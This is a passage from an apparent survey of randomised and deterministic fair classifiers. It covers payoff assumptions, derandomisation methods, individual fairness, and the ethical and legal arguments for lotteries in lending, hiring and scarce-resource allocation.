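Gupta and colleagues measure the gain from randomising by comparing the best achievable fairness with and without it at each level of the decision-maker's utility, then adding up the differences. For shared egalitarian rules, the total on test data is clearly positive for synthetic credit (0.38), hiring (0.24) and Home Credit (0.40). On German Credit it falls from 0.12 in training to 0.00 in testing, and on MIMIC-III it is 0.00 in both. These results do not fully support their claim that randomising brings fairness gains across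 all the datasets.

This calculation needs values between the rules on each front, so Gupta and colleagues interpolate. Straight-line interpolation between two cut-offs assigns the deterministic class results that only randomising could achieve, which may hide part of the benefit of randomising. They attribute occasional negative gains to the interpolation. That is right for training data, where the randomised class cannot do worse than the deterministic class. On test data it can do worse, as with the separate Rawlsian rules for German Credit, whose hypervolume falls from 0.98 to 0.97.

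### A lender that hardly minds defaults

These gains come from the asymmetric payoffs that Gupta and colleagues chose. In the synthetic credit data, a repaid loan earns the lender 28.5 and a default costs 0.44, so the lender expects to profit from any applicant with more than a 1.5% chance of repaying. In the hiring data, a good hire earns 50 and a bad one costs 2.5.

Gupta and colleagues take the applicants' payoffs from Hertweck and colleagues and cite the same work for the lender's, but in that work the lender loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan, the reverse of what Gupta and colleagues assume. The bank earns 10% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole loan on a default, so it breaks even only if the applicant has a 91% chance of repaying. When Gupta and colleagues tested different payoff ratios, they found no benefit from randomising in that range. The large egalitarian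 gains may therefore not appear in ordinary unsecured lending, where one default can wipe out the interest on many loans.

Gupta and colleagues anticipate this objection, saying that their constants are illustrative and that the overall pattern depends on structural properties such as symmetry and alignment. But the constants determine whether the payoffs are symmetric. Gupta and colleagues also repeated the German Credit experiment with a larger benefit for women whose loans are approved and repaid. Randomising again raised the training scores, from 0.47 to 0.52 for shared rules and from 0.92 to 0.97 for separate ones. The repeat experiment changed the applicants' payoffs but kept the lender's asymmetric.

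The medical example has a different problem, because the alignment formula counts payoffs that the decision cannot change. The decision is whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and the outcome is whether the patient survives. A survivor's payoff is 100 with or without the ventilator, while the payoff for a patient who dies is −40 with it and −20 without it. The model also assumes that ventilation does not affect survival. Under these assumptions, no patient can gain from ventilation, but the hospital gains by ventilating anyone with more than a one-in-seven chance of survival. The formula still classes the hospital and its patients as aligned because both value survival.

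### Deterministic rules missing from the comparison

The deterministic rules in these experiments always accept people above a cut-off. Wilms and Heitz (Heitz also worked on the experiments) show that the best deterministic rule sometimes accepts people below a cut-off instead. The absence of such rules probably explains much of what randomising adds to separate rules under the egalitarian measure with asymmetric payoffs.

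Suppose group A is better off and the lender has to lower A's utility to close the gap. With the synthetic credit payoffs, refusing an applicant who is certain to repay costs the lender 28.5 and lowers A's total utility by 11, a loss of 2.6 in profit per unit of utility. Refusing someone with a 50% chance of repaying costs 14 and lowers A's utility by only 3, a loss of 4.7 per unit. The cheapest way to close the gap is therefore to refuse A's best applicants and accept everyone below a cut-off.

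Making the cut-off stricter first excludes people who would probably default, which raises group A's utility because a default harms the borrower. A lottery refuses some good applicants along with the bad ones, so it closes the gap with less loss than a stricter cut-off, but with more loss than refusing the best applicants first.

With these payoffs for applicants, refusing the best applicants first is the cheaper method once a repaid loan earns the lender more than 2.2 times what a default costs. This helps explain why the measured gains grew with asymmetry. It also explains the Rawlsian results for separate rules in lending. A Rawlsian planner never wants to lower a group's utility for its own sake, so both planner and lender prefer applicants with higher scores. Ordinary cut-offs are then enough if scores are continuous.

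A fuller comparison would include both kinds of cut-off. Hertweck and colleagues did this on German Credit, trying 101 cut-offs in each direction for each group, or 40,804 combinations. They applied a Rawlsian measure to people who would repay and did not test lotteries, so their results do not show how much of the egalitarian gain would remain. Most of the rules on their front lost the bank money.

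Few lenders would want to use a rule that refuses the best applicants, and a lottery may well be less objectionable. But the levelling-down objection applies to both. In the extreme case where every applicant has the same 1/16 chance of a loan, all groups have the same utility, whatever their repayment rates. That utility is −0.31, so on average every group is worse off than if nobody had applied. Yet the rule gets a perfect egalitarian score and counts as a useful extension of the front in the hypervolume.

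### Another comparison of randomised and deterministic classifiers

In *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) also compare the two kinds of rule on fixed datasets, but they measure errors and gaps in acceptance rates instead of people's utilities. They combine many simple rules, each with one feature and one cut-off. The deterministic classifier takes a weighted vote, while the randomised one draws its classifier at random for each decision. They train both to minimise a guaranteed upper limit on error and unfairness for new people.

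The table gives averages over five runs on test data, with demographic parity as the fairness goal. The last column shows the result of giving everyone the more common prediction, based on the share of good outcomes in each dataset.

| Dataset and groups | Deterministic: error, gap | Randomised: error, gap | Same prediction for all: error, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 20.3%, 3.8 points | 42.6%, 0.9 points | 24%, 0 points |
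| Adult, race | 20.3%, 1.5 points | 20.3%, 1.5 points | 24%, 0 points |
| COMPAS, gender | 36.3%, 14.9 points | 49.4%, 2.3 points | 47%, 0 points |
| COMPAS, race | 36.3%, 17.0 points | 49.5%, 2.1 points | 47%, 0 points |

Wherever the randomised classifier has the smaller gap, it is less accurate and less fair than giving everyone the same prediction. It reduces the gap by making decisions close to coin tosses. Bastian and colleagues selected the models with the best fairness guarantee, which favours such extreme solutions, so a different choice from the same training runs might perform better. The deterministic classifier was also produced by adjusting the randomised one further, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomisation.

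They are wary of judging a randomised classifier by its average, because using a fair coin to choose between two completely unfair rules can give a measured unfairness of zero. As with the two scorecards, the equality is real only if the lender makes a separate random draw for each applicant.

The rule in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* is nearly deterministic, and its remaining randomness comes from a smoothing term that acts much like a lower β. An institution that needs a fixed answer can take the most probable decision. Doing the same for a sigmoid with a moderate β would restore the cut-off at γ and remove whatever randomisation had added.

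## Tests of consistency: similar people, different decisions

Institutions usually want consistent decisions, but a randomised rule can refuse an applicant on Monday and accept the same applicant on Tuesday. It can also accept one of two applicants with identical files and refuse the other. If a lender accepts each of them with probability π, using independent draws, their decisions differ with probability 2π(1 − π). This is 50% when π is 0.5 and about 10% when π is 0.95.

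### Applying twice

In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter and colleagues give the example of a randomised spam filter that blocks a message 99% of the time. A spammer who sends 300 copies then has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

Repeated applications can also undo group fairness. In Agarwal and Deshpande's population of 240, the lender accepts half of group A by lottery to match the 50% acceptance rate in group B. If everyone the lender refused applies again, group A's rate rises to 75%. Group B's rate stays at 50% because decisions about its members aren't random.

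The lender can prevent this by drawing a number between 0 and 1 once for each person, storing it, and accepting the person whenever their acceptance probability is at least that number. Someone who drew 0.6 and has an acceptance probability of 0.5 is then refused every time they apply. If a better credit history later raises their probability to 0.7, they get the loan. Two people with the same file can still get different decisions, because they may draw different numbers.

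### Individual fairness

Demographic parity permits obvious abuses, such as a company deliberately accepting unqualified members of a minority so that it can later cite their failures as a reason to discriminate. To rule this out, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose *individual fairness*. Two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different they are for the decision at hand. Xue and colleagues use the same kind of limit. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the distance, and want it to be public. A linear program then finds the lender's best rule that meets this condition for every pair of applicants. Choosing the distance is the hard part, and they admit that in practice it will only be society's best approximation.

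A deterministic rule rarely satisfies this condition. Suppose the applicants form a line in which each is at a distance of 0.01 from the next. If the lender is certain to accept one of them, it must give the next at least a 99% chance, which for a deterministic rule means certain acceptance. The same applies to each applicant after that, so the lender has to accept everyone or no one. Sharp cut-offs therefore also conflict with the condition, since they can give a 0% chance to an applicant who scores 0.699 and a 100% chance to one who scores 0.701.

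However, similar chances do not guarantee similar results. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare pairs of applicants whose scores differ by 0.01:

| Rule | Largest difference in chances within a pair | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.7 | 100 points | 1% |
| Chance rises from 0% at 0.6 to 100% at 0.8, separate draw for each person | 5 points | About 7% |
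| One cut-off for everyone, drawn at random between 0.6 and 0.8 | 5 points | 1% |

The smooth rule with separate draws keeps differences between similar people's chances within a sensible limit, yet it gives different decisions to about seven times as many similar pairs as the sharp cut-off does. Which rule is more consistent depends on whether one compares people's chances before the draw or their decisions after it.

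### Rounding, and the limit set by identical files

Derandomisation replaces a randomised rule with a deterministic one that has nearly the same group-level rates. The standard method is rounding, which accepts everyone whose acceptance probability is above one half. Rounding minimises expected errors when the number is a prediction of the outcome. But an acceptance probability sets how often to accept, and rounding discards that rate. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a rule that accepts everyone with probability 0.51, which refuses 49% of people before rounding and nobody after it. In the earlier equalised-odds example, people above group A's cut-off had a 75% chance of acceptance. Rounding would accept them all and bring back the gap that the lottery had closed.

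Cotter and colleagues also prove a limit for every deterministic rule. If a share m of a group has exactly the same file x, there is some rate that every deterministic rule misses by at least

m · min(π(x), 1 − π(x))

This is because a deterministic rule accepts either all of these people or none. The limit is 50 percentage points for the 120 identical members of group A, who each have a 50% chance, and 0.3 points for a file that 1% of a group shares and that has a 30% chance. A deterministic rule might match the group's overall acceptance rate by making up the difference among other people, but it cannot preserve every possible rate at once.

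### Hashing the file

Hashing comes close to this limit. The lender hashes each file to a number between 0 and 1, and accepts the applicant if their acceptance probability is at least that number. With 10,000 equally common kinds of file in a group, each of the group's rates typically differs from the original by at most half a percentage point. Cotter and colleagues' guarantee is looser because it covers several rates at once and is more conservative. For four rates at 95% confidence, it bounds the error at about 4.5 points, or 0.45 points with a million kinds of file.

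Hashing cannot separate people with identical files, such as the members of group A in the population of 240. The lender could hash an application number instead, which would divide group A roughly in half. But this number contains no information about the applicant, so the result is a lottery drawn in advance. If each new application gets a new number, people can also improve their chances by reapplying, so the lender would need a permanent identifier for each person.

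Cotter and colleagues tested derandomisation on six datasets. They trained models to maximise the sum of the true positive rates at four fixed false positive rates, while keeping each true positive rate for a protected group within one percentage point of the rate for the whole population. Training produced mixtures of three to five linear models. They compared rounding and hashing with *variable binning*, which divides similar files among the models in proportion to their weights. The first number in each cell is the change in the sum of the four true positive rates when the deterministic rule replaces the mixture, and the second is the largest change in the fairness measure, both on the training data.

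| Dataset | Rounding | Hashing | Variable binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities | 0.007, 1 point | 0.001, 0 points | 0.002, 0 points |
| COMPAS | 0.002, 1 point | 0.001, 1 point | 0.001, 1 point |
| Law School | 0.118, 12 points | 0.004, 1 point | 0.000, 1 point |
| Adult | 0.002, 4 points | 0.005, 1 point | 0.000, 1 point |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 0.025, 4 points | 0.000, 1 point | 0.014, 1 point |
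| Matching business descriptions | 0.015, 2 points | 0.000, 1 point | 0.000, 1 point |

On the Law School data, rounding changed the four rates by an average of about 3 points and the fairness measure by 12 points, far more than the one-point tolerance. Hashing hardly changed the sum of the rates. On test data, rounding changed the sum by 0.099 and hashing changed it by 0.001, though hashing still changed the fairness measure by 3 points there and on COMPAS. Rounding did little harm on COMPAS, probably because the models in that mixture disagreed about few people.

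This task had 24 constraints, and the mixtures met them much better than the best single model saved during training. In the earlier benchmarks, which mostly had fewer constraints, a single model often did about as well. On the Law School data, the hashed rule stayed much closer to the mixture than the best single model did, and it didn't need a separate draw for each person. The advantage there came from combining several models, so it is not evidence that the final decisions need to be random.

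Hashing does not ensure that similar files get the same decision. A spammer who adds a space to a blocked message, or an applicant who changes their stated income by a cent, may get a different answer. The lender can reduce this problem by grouping similar files into clusters and giving every file in a cluster the same number, but the rates become less accurate as the clusters get larger.

Variable binning needs fewer bins than hashing for the same accuracy. With the two scorecards from the earlier example, the lender would order the similar applicants in each cluster, then use rule 1 for the first third and rule 2 for the rest. However, variable binning can be unreliable. In a second task, where the models predicted numbers such as students' grades, it moved the fairness measure by up to 18 points on test data, compared with at most 7 for hashing.

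### One draw for everyone, or one for each neighbourhood

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that hashing is nearly as inconsistent as it can be. When the lender picks its hash function at random, two people whose acceptance probabilities are close to 50% get different decisions about half the time, however similar they are. This is as often as if the lender tossed a separate coin for each person.

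The most consistent alternative is to draw a single number r and accept everyone whose acceptance probability is at least r. People with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55 then get different decisions only if r falls between the two, which happens 5% of the time. But as with the two scorecards, using one draw for everyone can leave the group rates far from their averages.

Wu and colleagues leave the effect on group fairness to future work, but the effect on demographic parity is easy to work out. Parity requires only that the *average* acceptance probability is the same in both groups. Suppose everyone in group A has a 40% chance of acceptance, while in group B the lender accepts 40% of people for certain and refuses the rest. If the lender uses one random draw for everybody, it accepts 40% of B but either everyone or no one in A. Parity holds for every possible draw only if each acceptance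 probability is equally common in both groups.

Wu and colleagues' own method is a compromise based on locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts people into buckets so that the chance of two people landing in different buckets equals the distance between them. Each bucket gets its own random-looking cut-off. If two people at distance d originally had chances of a positive decision that differed by at most d, the probability that they now get different decisions is at most 1.5d plus a small rounding term.

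In Wu and colleagues' example, this means that on average at most 8% of pairs within a distance of 0.05 get different decisions. The guarantee is weaker for any one choice of hash functions, with at least a 75% probability that at most 24% of those pairs get different decisions. The group rates vary less if people are spread evenly over many buckets. People with identical files always land in the same bucket, so this method cannot divide a tied block either.

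If features vary continuously, any deterministic rule that accepts some people and refuses others must give different decisions to some people who are almost identical. Choosing at random among N such rules does not fully solve this, because some nearly identical pair still has at least a 1/N chance of getting different decisions.

### A curve in place of a fixed lottery

Hardt and colleagues' lottery for equalised odds gave white applicants with credit scores from 25 up to 50 a 50% chance of a loan. Small and colleagues point out that someone with a score of 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default as someone with 49.5, yet both have the same chance of a loan. Someone with 24.5 has no chance of one, although they are only 1.03 times as likely to default as the person with 25.

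Small and colleagues therefore let the chance rise continuously from 0% at the lower cut-off to 100% at the upper one. Their simplest curve consists of two straight lines. Let p be the average chance over the interval between the cut-offs. The first line rises to p over a share 1 − p of the interval, and the second rises from p to 100% over the rest. This shape keeps the average at p if scores are evenly spread. Real scores are not evenly spread, so Small and colleagues search for new cut-offs and a new p that satisfy equalised odds.

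For white applicants, their linear curve runs from 9.5 to 52 with p = 0.348, which gives these chances:

| Credit score | Fixed lottery | Linear curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0% | 7% |
| 24.5 | 0% | 19% |
| 25 | 50% | 19% |
| 49.5 | 50% | 89% |
| 50 | 100% | 91% |

They tested four shapes of curve on the credit data, and on COMPAS with groups defined by race and sex. Accuracy changed by less than 0.03 percentage points for every group, and equalised odds still held almost exactly. A group's accuracy depends only on its acceptance rates among repayers and defaulters, so the slight improvement they attribute to the curves in the credit data can only come from small differences in those rates.

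The curve also widens the range of scores in which chance decides whether a white applicant gets a loan, from 25 to 42.5 points. Some people who were certain to get a loan no longer are, while others get a small chance for the first time. For black applicants, the range shrinks from 61.5 points to 22, but within it the chance of a loan rises by up to 22 percentage points for each score point. That is still steep, though much gentler than the old jump from 0 to 97.2%.

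The method also leaves the hardest case unchanged, since Hispanic applicants still face a single cut-off at a score of 30. Smoothing it would put their rates below their ROC curve, and every other group would have to match these worse rates. Because of this cut-off, the rule also fails Small and colleagues' own criterion of *equalised individual odds*, which requires any chance available in one group to be available at some score in every other group. For example, a white applicant can have a 19% chance, which no Hispanic applicant can have because their chances are all 0% or 100%.

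### Applicants who adapt to the rule

A sharp cut-off causes another inconsistency if applicants can improve their scores at a cost. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to every applicant, the cut-off is 0.7, and raising a score by 0.1 costs 1. People between 0.6 and 0.7 raise their score to 0.7 and get the loan, while people below 0.6 do not try. Someone at 0.601 therefore pays almost the full value of the loan to get it, while someone at 0.599 does not try and gets no loan.

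*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* proves that a fixed cut-off violates any limit on how fast the chance of acceptance, or the expected cost of adapting, may change between similar applicants. The proof assumes that people with different features have sufficiently different scores. A random cut-off can satisfy such limits if its distribution is spread widely enough. The lender caps the cut-off's probability density at L and uses a linear program to find the most accurate distribution under that cap. With L = 0.1, the cut-off has to spread over at least ten score points.

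This reduced accuracy by very different amounts on two datasets. The experiments measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

| Data and rule | F1 score | Largest change in chance per unit of distance | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, fixed cut-off | 0.986 | 4.42 | 36 points |
| Credit, L = 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.10 | 36 points |
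| Law School, fixed cut-off | 0.680 | 3.16 | 44 points |
| Law School, L = 1 | 0.587 | 0.56 | 48 points |
| Law School, L = 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.18 | 35 points |

The fixed cut-offs have finite values in the third column only because the data contain a limited number of people. With more people just above and below each cut-off, these values would grow without limit.

Treating similar people similarly did not reliably narrow the gap between groups. The gap stayed the same in the credit data, and in the Law School data it grew and then shrank as the cut-off became more spread out. Adding a demographic parity constraint reduced the gap but lowered the F1 score. In the credit data, deterministic cut-offs for each group left a gap of about 11 points with an F1 score of 0.857. Random cut-offs with the same gap scored 0.818, and reducing the gap to 5 points lowered their score to 0.756. Part of the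 difference in F1 between deterministic and random cut-offs may come from the training goals, since the deterministic cut-offs maximised F1 while the random ones minimised errors.

Exact parity sometimes had no solution, so the method allows a small gap. A lottery with the same odds for everyone would always satisfy both kinds of fairness, but it would have to mix a rule that accepts everyone with one that accepts no one, and the method excludes both rules.

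The model also assumes that applicants respond to the cut-off after the lender has drawn it. If they knew only the odds of each cut-off, some would pay to improve their score and still be rejected. The calculated costs do not include this case.

### Similar treatment within and between groups

Individual fairness sometimes brings the groups' acceptance rates close together without a separate constraint. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap it allows equals the *earthmover distance* between the groups, which is the average distance members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. If every member of B has a counterpart in A at a distance of 0.1, the acceptance rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

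If the groups differ more, individual fairness and exact parity can leave the lender with no useful rule. Dwork and colleagues describe such a case, illustrated here with 1,000 people. All 100 members of a minority have low credit scores, as do 100 members of the majority, while the other 800 have high scores. People within each score range are almost identical, so individual fairness requires the minority to have the same chance of a loan as low-scoring members of the majority. Parity requires the minority's chance to match the majority's average. Both conditions hold only if the high scorers have the same chance as everyone else.

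Dwork and colleagues' solution can always achieve exact parity, but it guarantees similar chances for similar people only within each group. It matches each minority member with a probability distribution over majority members. These distributions are as close as possible to the people they are matched with, while together representing every majority member equally. Each minority member then gets the average chance of their matches. The rule can violate individual fairness between groups, but the average violation is no larger than the average distance between people and their matches.

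Suppose the lender in the example accepts the 800 high scorers in the majority and refuses the 100 low scorers. Every minority member then has an 89% chance of acceptance, while an almost identical member of the majority has none. A deterministic rule with the same acceptance rates would accept 89 of the 100 minority members and refuse 11 who are almost identical to them.

Dwork and colleagues also suggest changing the distance itself. One argument for affirmative action is that unequal access to resources hides some people's potential, so the strongest members of a disadvantaged group may really resemble the strongest members of the other group. If both groups have a range of scores without large ties, the lender could rank people within their own group and give those of the same rank the same chance of acceptance. This would satisfy parity exactly and treat people of similar rank similarly,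 both within and between groups. Parity would hold even if the lender used a single random draw for everyone, because each acceptance probability would be equally common in both groups. But the rule would have to use group membership, and two people with the same credit score could have very different chances.

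## Ethical arguments and experience with real lotteries

In the proofs and experiments, a lender uses a lottery to reach a required acceptance rate or to collect data about people it would otherwise refuse. Some philosophers argue that fairness itself calls for a lottery when several people have a claim to something and there is not enough for all of them, whether or not anyone has set a constraint for groups.

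Lotteries held by schools, hospitals and research funders provide evidence on whether people accept lotteries and whether institutions can run them. Most of these lotteries impose no group constraint, so they provide hardly any evidence on whether a randomised rule is the best way to satisfy one.

### A chance for every claim

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires choosing people at random and finds the utilitarian answer inadequate. If two patients would benefit equally from the only available kidney, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer a coin toss to simply picking one of them, because the expected benefit is the same either way.

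Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* reconstructs Broome's own answer from this and a later paper. The answer starts from *claims*. A person has a claim to a good when a reason for giving it to them amounts to a duty towards them. Claims can come from need, a right or a debt of gratitude. Fairness depends only on how people with claims do relative to each other. People with equal claims should be treated equally, and people with stronger claims should get more than those with weaker ones.

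Taken strictly, this makes it perfectly fair to give the kidney to neither patient. Broome accepts that because he considers fairness only part of morality, and the benefit of saving a life usually outweighs it. If one patient gets the kidney, the outcome is unequal, but a coin toss still treats the two equally in one respect by giving them the same chance. A coin toss is therefore less fair than wasting the kidney but fairer than just picking someone. Other reasons can outweigh this kind of fairness too. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that you should save the five without tossing a coin.

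The argument fits scarce goods, such as kidneys or interviews, much better than loans from a bank with enough money for every good borrower. Broome could count the levelling down in the equalised-odds example as a gain in fairness, since repayers in both groups then had the same chance of a loan, but wasting the kidney would be the same kind of gain.

### A weighted lottery

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) turns Broome's theory into two conditions. Everyone with a claim must have some chance, and a stronger claim must give a better chance. Picking the people with the highest scores violates the first condition, and a lottery with equal odds violates the second.

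Their weighted lottery fills one place at a time. In each round, a person's chance is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of the claims still in the draw. In this invented example, four people apply for two training places, and the strength of a claim is the probability that the training would help.

| Strength of claim | Two strongest get in | Weighted lottery | Partial lottery |
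|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 46% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| People helped, on average | 1.50 | 1.28 | 1.42 |

The claims add up to 2, so the chances in the first round are 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%. If the strongest applicant wins that round, the remaining claims add up to 1.1, and in the second round the other three have chances of 55%, 36% and 9%. The third column combines both rounds. The first applicant's claim is nine times as strong as the last applicant's, but the first applicant's overall chance is only about six times as high, because the strongest applicants tend to leave the draw early. Exactly proportional chances would be 90%, 60%, 40% and 10%.

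The *partial lottery* gives half the places to the people with the strongest claims and fills the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off. It keeps most of the benefit, but it no longer meets the first condition for the applicant at 0.1.

### The same people refused everywhere

Jain and colleagues' second argument concerns the combined effect of decisions by many institutions. They cite a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring software vendor. If these companies all rank people the same way, someone with an unlucky score may be rejected by every employer they try, even if each rejection looks reasonable on its own.

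The *systemic exclusion rate* is the share of people whom every decision-maker refuses. Suppose three institutions each have two training places and the same four applicants. If all three choose the two applicants with the strongest claims, they all refuse the same two people, and the rate is 50%. Three independent weighted lotteries reduce it to 22%, and three partial lotteries reduce it to 32%. The lotteries spread the same number of places among more people.

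In simulations by Jain and colleagues, most claims were close to the average and there were places for a quarter of the people. A partial lottery lowered expected utility by about 2% and the exclusion rate by more than 20% when there were at least three decision-makers.

The draws have to be independent. A lender can store each applicant's random number so that people can't keep reapplying until they win. If lenders shared that number, an unlucky applicant would lose everywhere, which would recreate the problem. The measure overstates exclusion where people can use only one offer. Once the strongest candidate has taken a job at the first company, the second has to move down its list even without a lottery.

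### Uncertain predictions

An institution rarely knows how strong a person's claim is. Jain and colleagues tested their proposals on the 2003 Swiss unemployment records of 78,294 people who had received no assistance. The aim was to offer help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, with places for a quarter of them.

One lottery covered the people closest to the cut-off. The other used 11 versions of the model, each trained on a different half of the training data. People whom all 11 versions put in the top quarter got a place, and everyone else's chance depended on how many versions put them there. Both lotteries randomised the same number of places. This table shows the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed for a year.

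| Model | Places filled by lottery | No lottery | Lottery near the cut-off | Lottery where versions disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 58.9% | 61.5% |

The losses are small except with the decision tree. The second lottery uses 11 trained models and the first uses one, which makes the comparison between them less informative. Averaging the predictions of the 11 trees and choosing the top quarter would use the same information as the second lottery without a random draw, and might have performed better than both lotteries.

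Jain and colleagues suggest that the lost utility may not be real where predictions are this uncertain. But uncertainty alone is not a reason to randomise. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove that if a research funder trusts its probabilities, however vague, some deterministic choice always maximises its expected utility. This is also why the lender in the first example could not gain from a coin toss.

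Their case for a lottery therefore depends on the funder having no probabilities it trusts. It knows only a range for the quality of each proposal, and if two ranges overlap, it cannot tell which proposal is better. If it has one grant for two such proposals and simply picks one, it might pick the worse, so its worst-case chance of funding the better one is zero. A coin toss makes that chance 50%, whichever proposal is better. The parole board's coin gave similar protection against an opponent who knew the method but could not predict the draw.

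The method, called MERIT, extends this to thousands of proposals. It chooses the odds that maximise the number of truly top proposals the funder can expect in the worst case, and it never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose whole range lies above that of the funded proposal. On data from conferences and a funder, it did better than the existing lotteries by this worst-case measure, as expected, since it optimises that measure. When the researchers simulated reviews from a known probability model, it did about as well as a good deterministic ranking, so a funder that cares about the average result has little to gain from it.

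### When the weaker claim wins

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce a terrible result. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life is worth a thousand times as much as a finger, the weights would give the second person about one chance in a thousand. Hooker sees no reason to take even that small a risk of letting the first person die.

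Piller answers that Broome does not recommend a draw here. An institution has to weigh the unfairness of giving someone with a weaker claim no chance against the risk that this person wins. If the claims call for odds of 51 to 49, giving the second person no chance is a serious slight, and little would be lost if they won. At 90 to 10, the slight is smaller and a win for the weaker claimant would be much more unfair. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when claims are of similar strength, and the partial lottery of Jain and colleagues follows the same idea. Neither settles how similar the claims must be, which is a moral judgement that cannot be left to an algorithm.

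A related worry is that nobody can calculate the weights. Jain and colleagues reply that every way of allocating scarce goods has to compare claims. This reply is only partly convincing, because a weighted lottery requires knowing how much stronger one claim is than another, while a ranking requires only their order. A score that predicts repayment or survival may also be a poor measure of what a person is due. Drawing lots with equal odds among people near the cut-off avoids most of this difficulty, which may be why funders prefer it.

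### What a losing ticket is worth

Henning's *From Choice to Chance?* questions whether lotteries are ever morally required, since someone who loses a draw for a kidney is no healthier for having had a chance. If several hungry people had only one can of food, giving everyone a can opener before deciding who gets the can would not console those who go without, even though each had a reason to want an opener while the decision was open. Henning thinks that chances are similar, in that people have a reason to want one before the draw but losers are not consoled by having had it.

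In another of his examples, a rescuer can save only one of two people. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. If you have no idea whose name it is, your prospects are the same either way, and you have no reason to give anything up to get the coin toss. If you think the name is slightly more likely to be yours, you should hope the rescuer uses the paper. If having a chance were a benefit in its own right, the coin toss would be worth something extra.

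Piller replies that Broome's argument never needed the chance to be a benefit, because equal odds matter as a way of treating people equally, even if the loser gains nothing. This defends Broome better than it defends Jain and colleagues, who describe a chance as the next best thing to receiving the good. A sceptic can still ask why equal treatment in the draw should matter so much when the results are unequal.

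Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, gives a further defence that does not depend on the value of a ticket. He argues that when claims are equal, a lottery is better than an auction because it shuts out unjust influences. He was writing after a lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, in England, had caused considerable public outcry. The advantage of a lottery is smaller for a bank that already applies a fixed rule, because such a rule also leaves no room for favouritism once the bank has chosen it. Bias in the score remains, and a lottery weighted by that score inherits part of it.

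### Explaining a refusal by lot

Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, starts from the idea that the losers of a draw ought to get a reason to accept the result. "You were unlucky" is an incomplete reason because it does not explain why the institution left the matter to luck. Piller gives the example of a lecturer who marks essays by rolling dice. The lecturer treats every student the same way, yet they can all complain that nobody assessed their work. A lender that uses a lottery should therefore be able to explain which facts put the applicant in the draw and why those facts could not settle the case.

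A lottery among tied applicants is fairly easy to explain. The lender can tell an applicant that 120 people had the same score and that it had to choose 60 of them. A mixture of trained models is harder to explain, because one model may have been certain to approve the applicant and another certain to refuse. The lender would have to justify using both.

American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, failing to reach a qualifying score is not a specific enough reason, and it is unclear whether losing a lottery would be. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In a February 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure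 it actually applied in a way the person can understand, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. A lottery with published odds could probably meet that standard more easily than a neural network.

Odds that depend on group membership raise a separate legal problem. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. Calling the rule a lottery is unlikely to help, because in the equalised-odds example an applicant from group A with a 75% chance of a loan could still point out that a member of group B with the same score was certain to get one. A lottery that treats everyone with the same score alike avoids this objection.

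### Draws that anyone can check

Applicants cannot tell from the result whether a draw was honest. If a bank's software generates its own random numbers, an employee could run it several times and keep the list they like best. The Swiss National Science Foundation deals with this by drawing papers from a glass jar in public.

A jar is awkward when people have different odds, but one public random number is still enough. Goldberg and colleagues use *systematic sampling*, a method from 1949. In the training example, the exactly proportional chances are laid end to end along a line of length 2. The first applicant covers the stretch from 0 to 0.9, the second from 0.9 to 1.5, the third from 1.5 to 1.9 and the last from 1.9 to 2. A random number is then drawn between 0 and 1, and the applicants who cover that point and the point exactly 1 further along are selected. A draw of 0.3 selects the first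 two applicants, and a draw of 0.95 selects the second and the fourth. Each person's chance of selection equals the length of their stretch.

If the institution publishes the order and the odds beforehand, and takes the random number from a source it does not control, such as a later national lottery draw, anyone can repeat the calculation. It can give each applicant a code to protect their privacy.

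This secures only the last step. An institution could still manipulate the scores or decide who enters the draw, and applicants could try to enter more than once. A German foundation that began drawing lots among short applications had to exclude identical or very similar entries from the same group of people.

### Experimenting on applicants

An exploring policy adds a further difficulty because the institution uses chance to learn from the people it decides about. The public may dislike this even when nobody is worse off. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas from health care to poverty reduction. Participants often called a randomised comparison of two policies inappropriate, although they found it appropriate to impose either policy on everyone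 untested.

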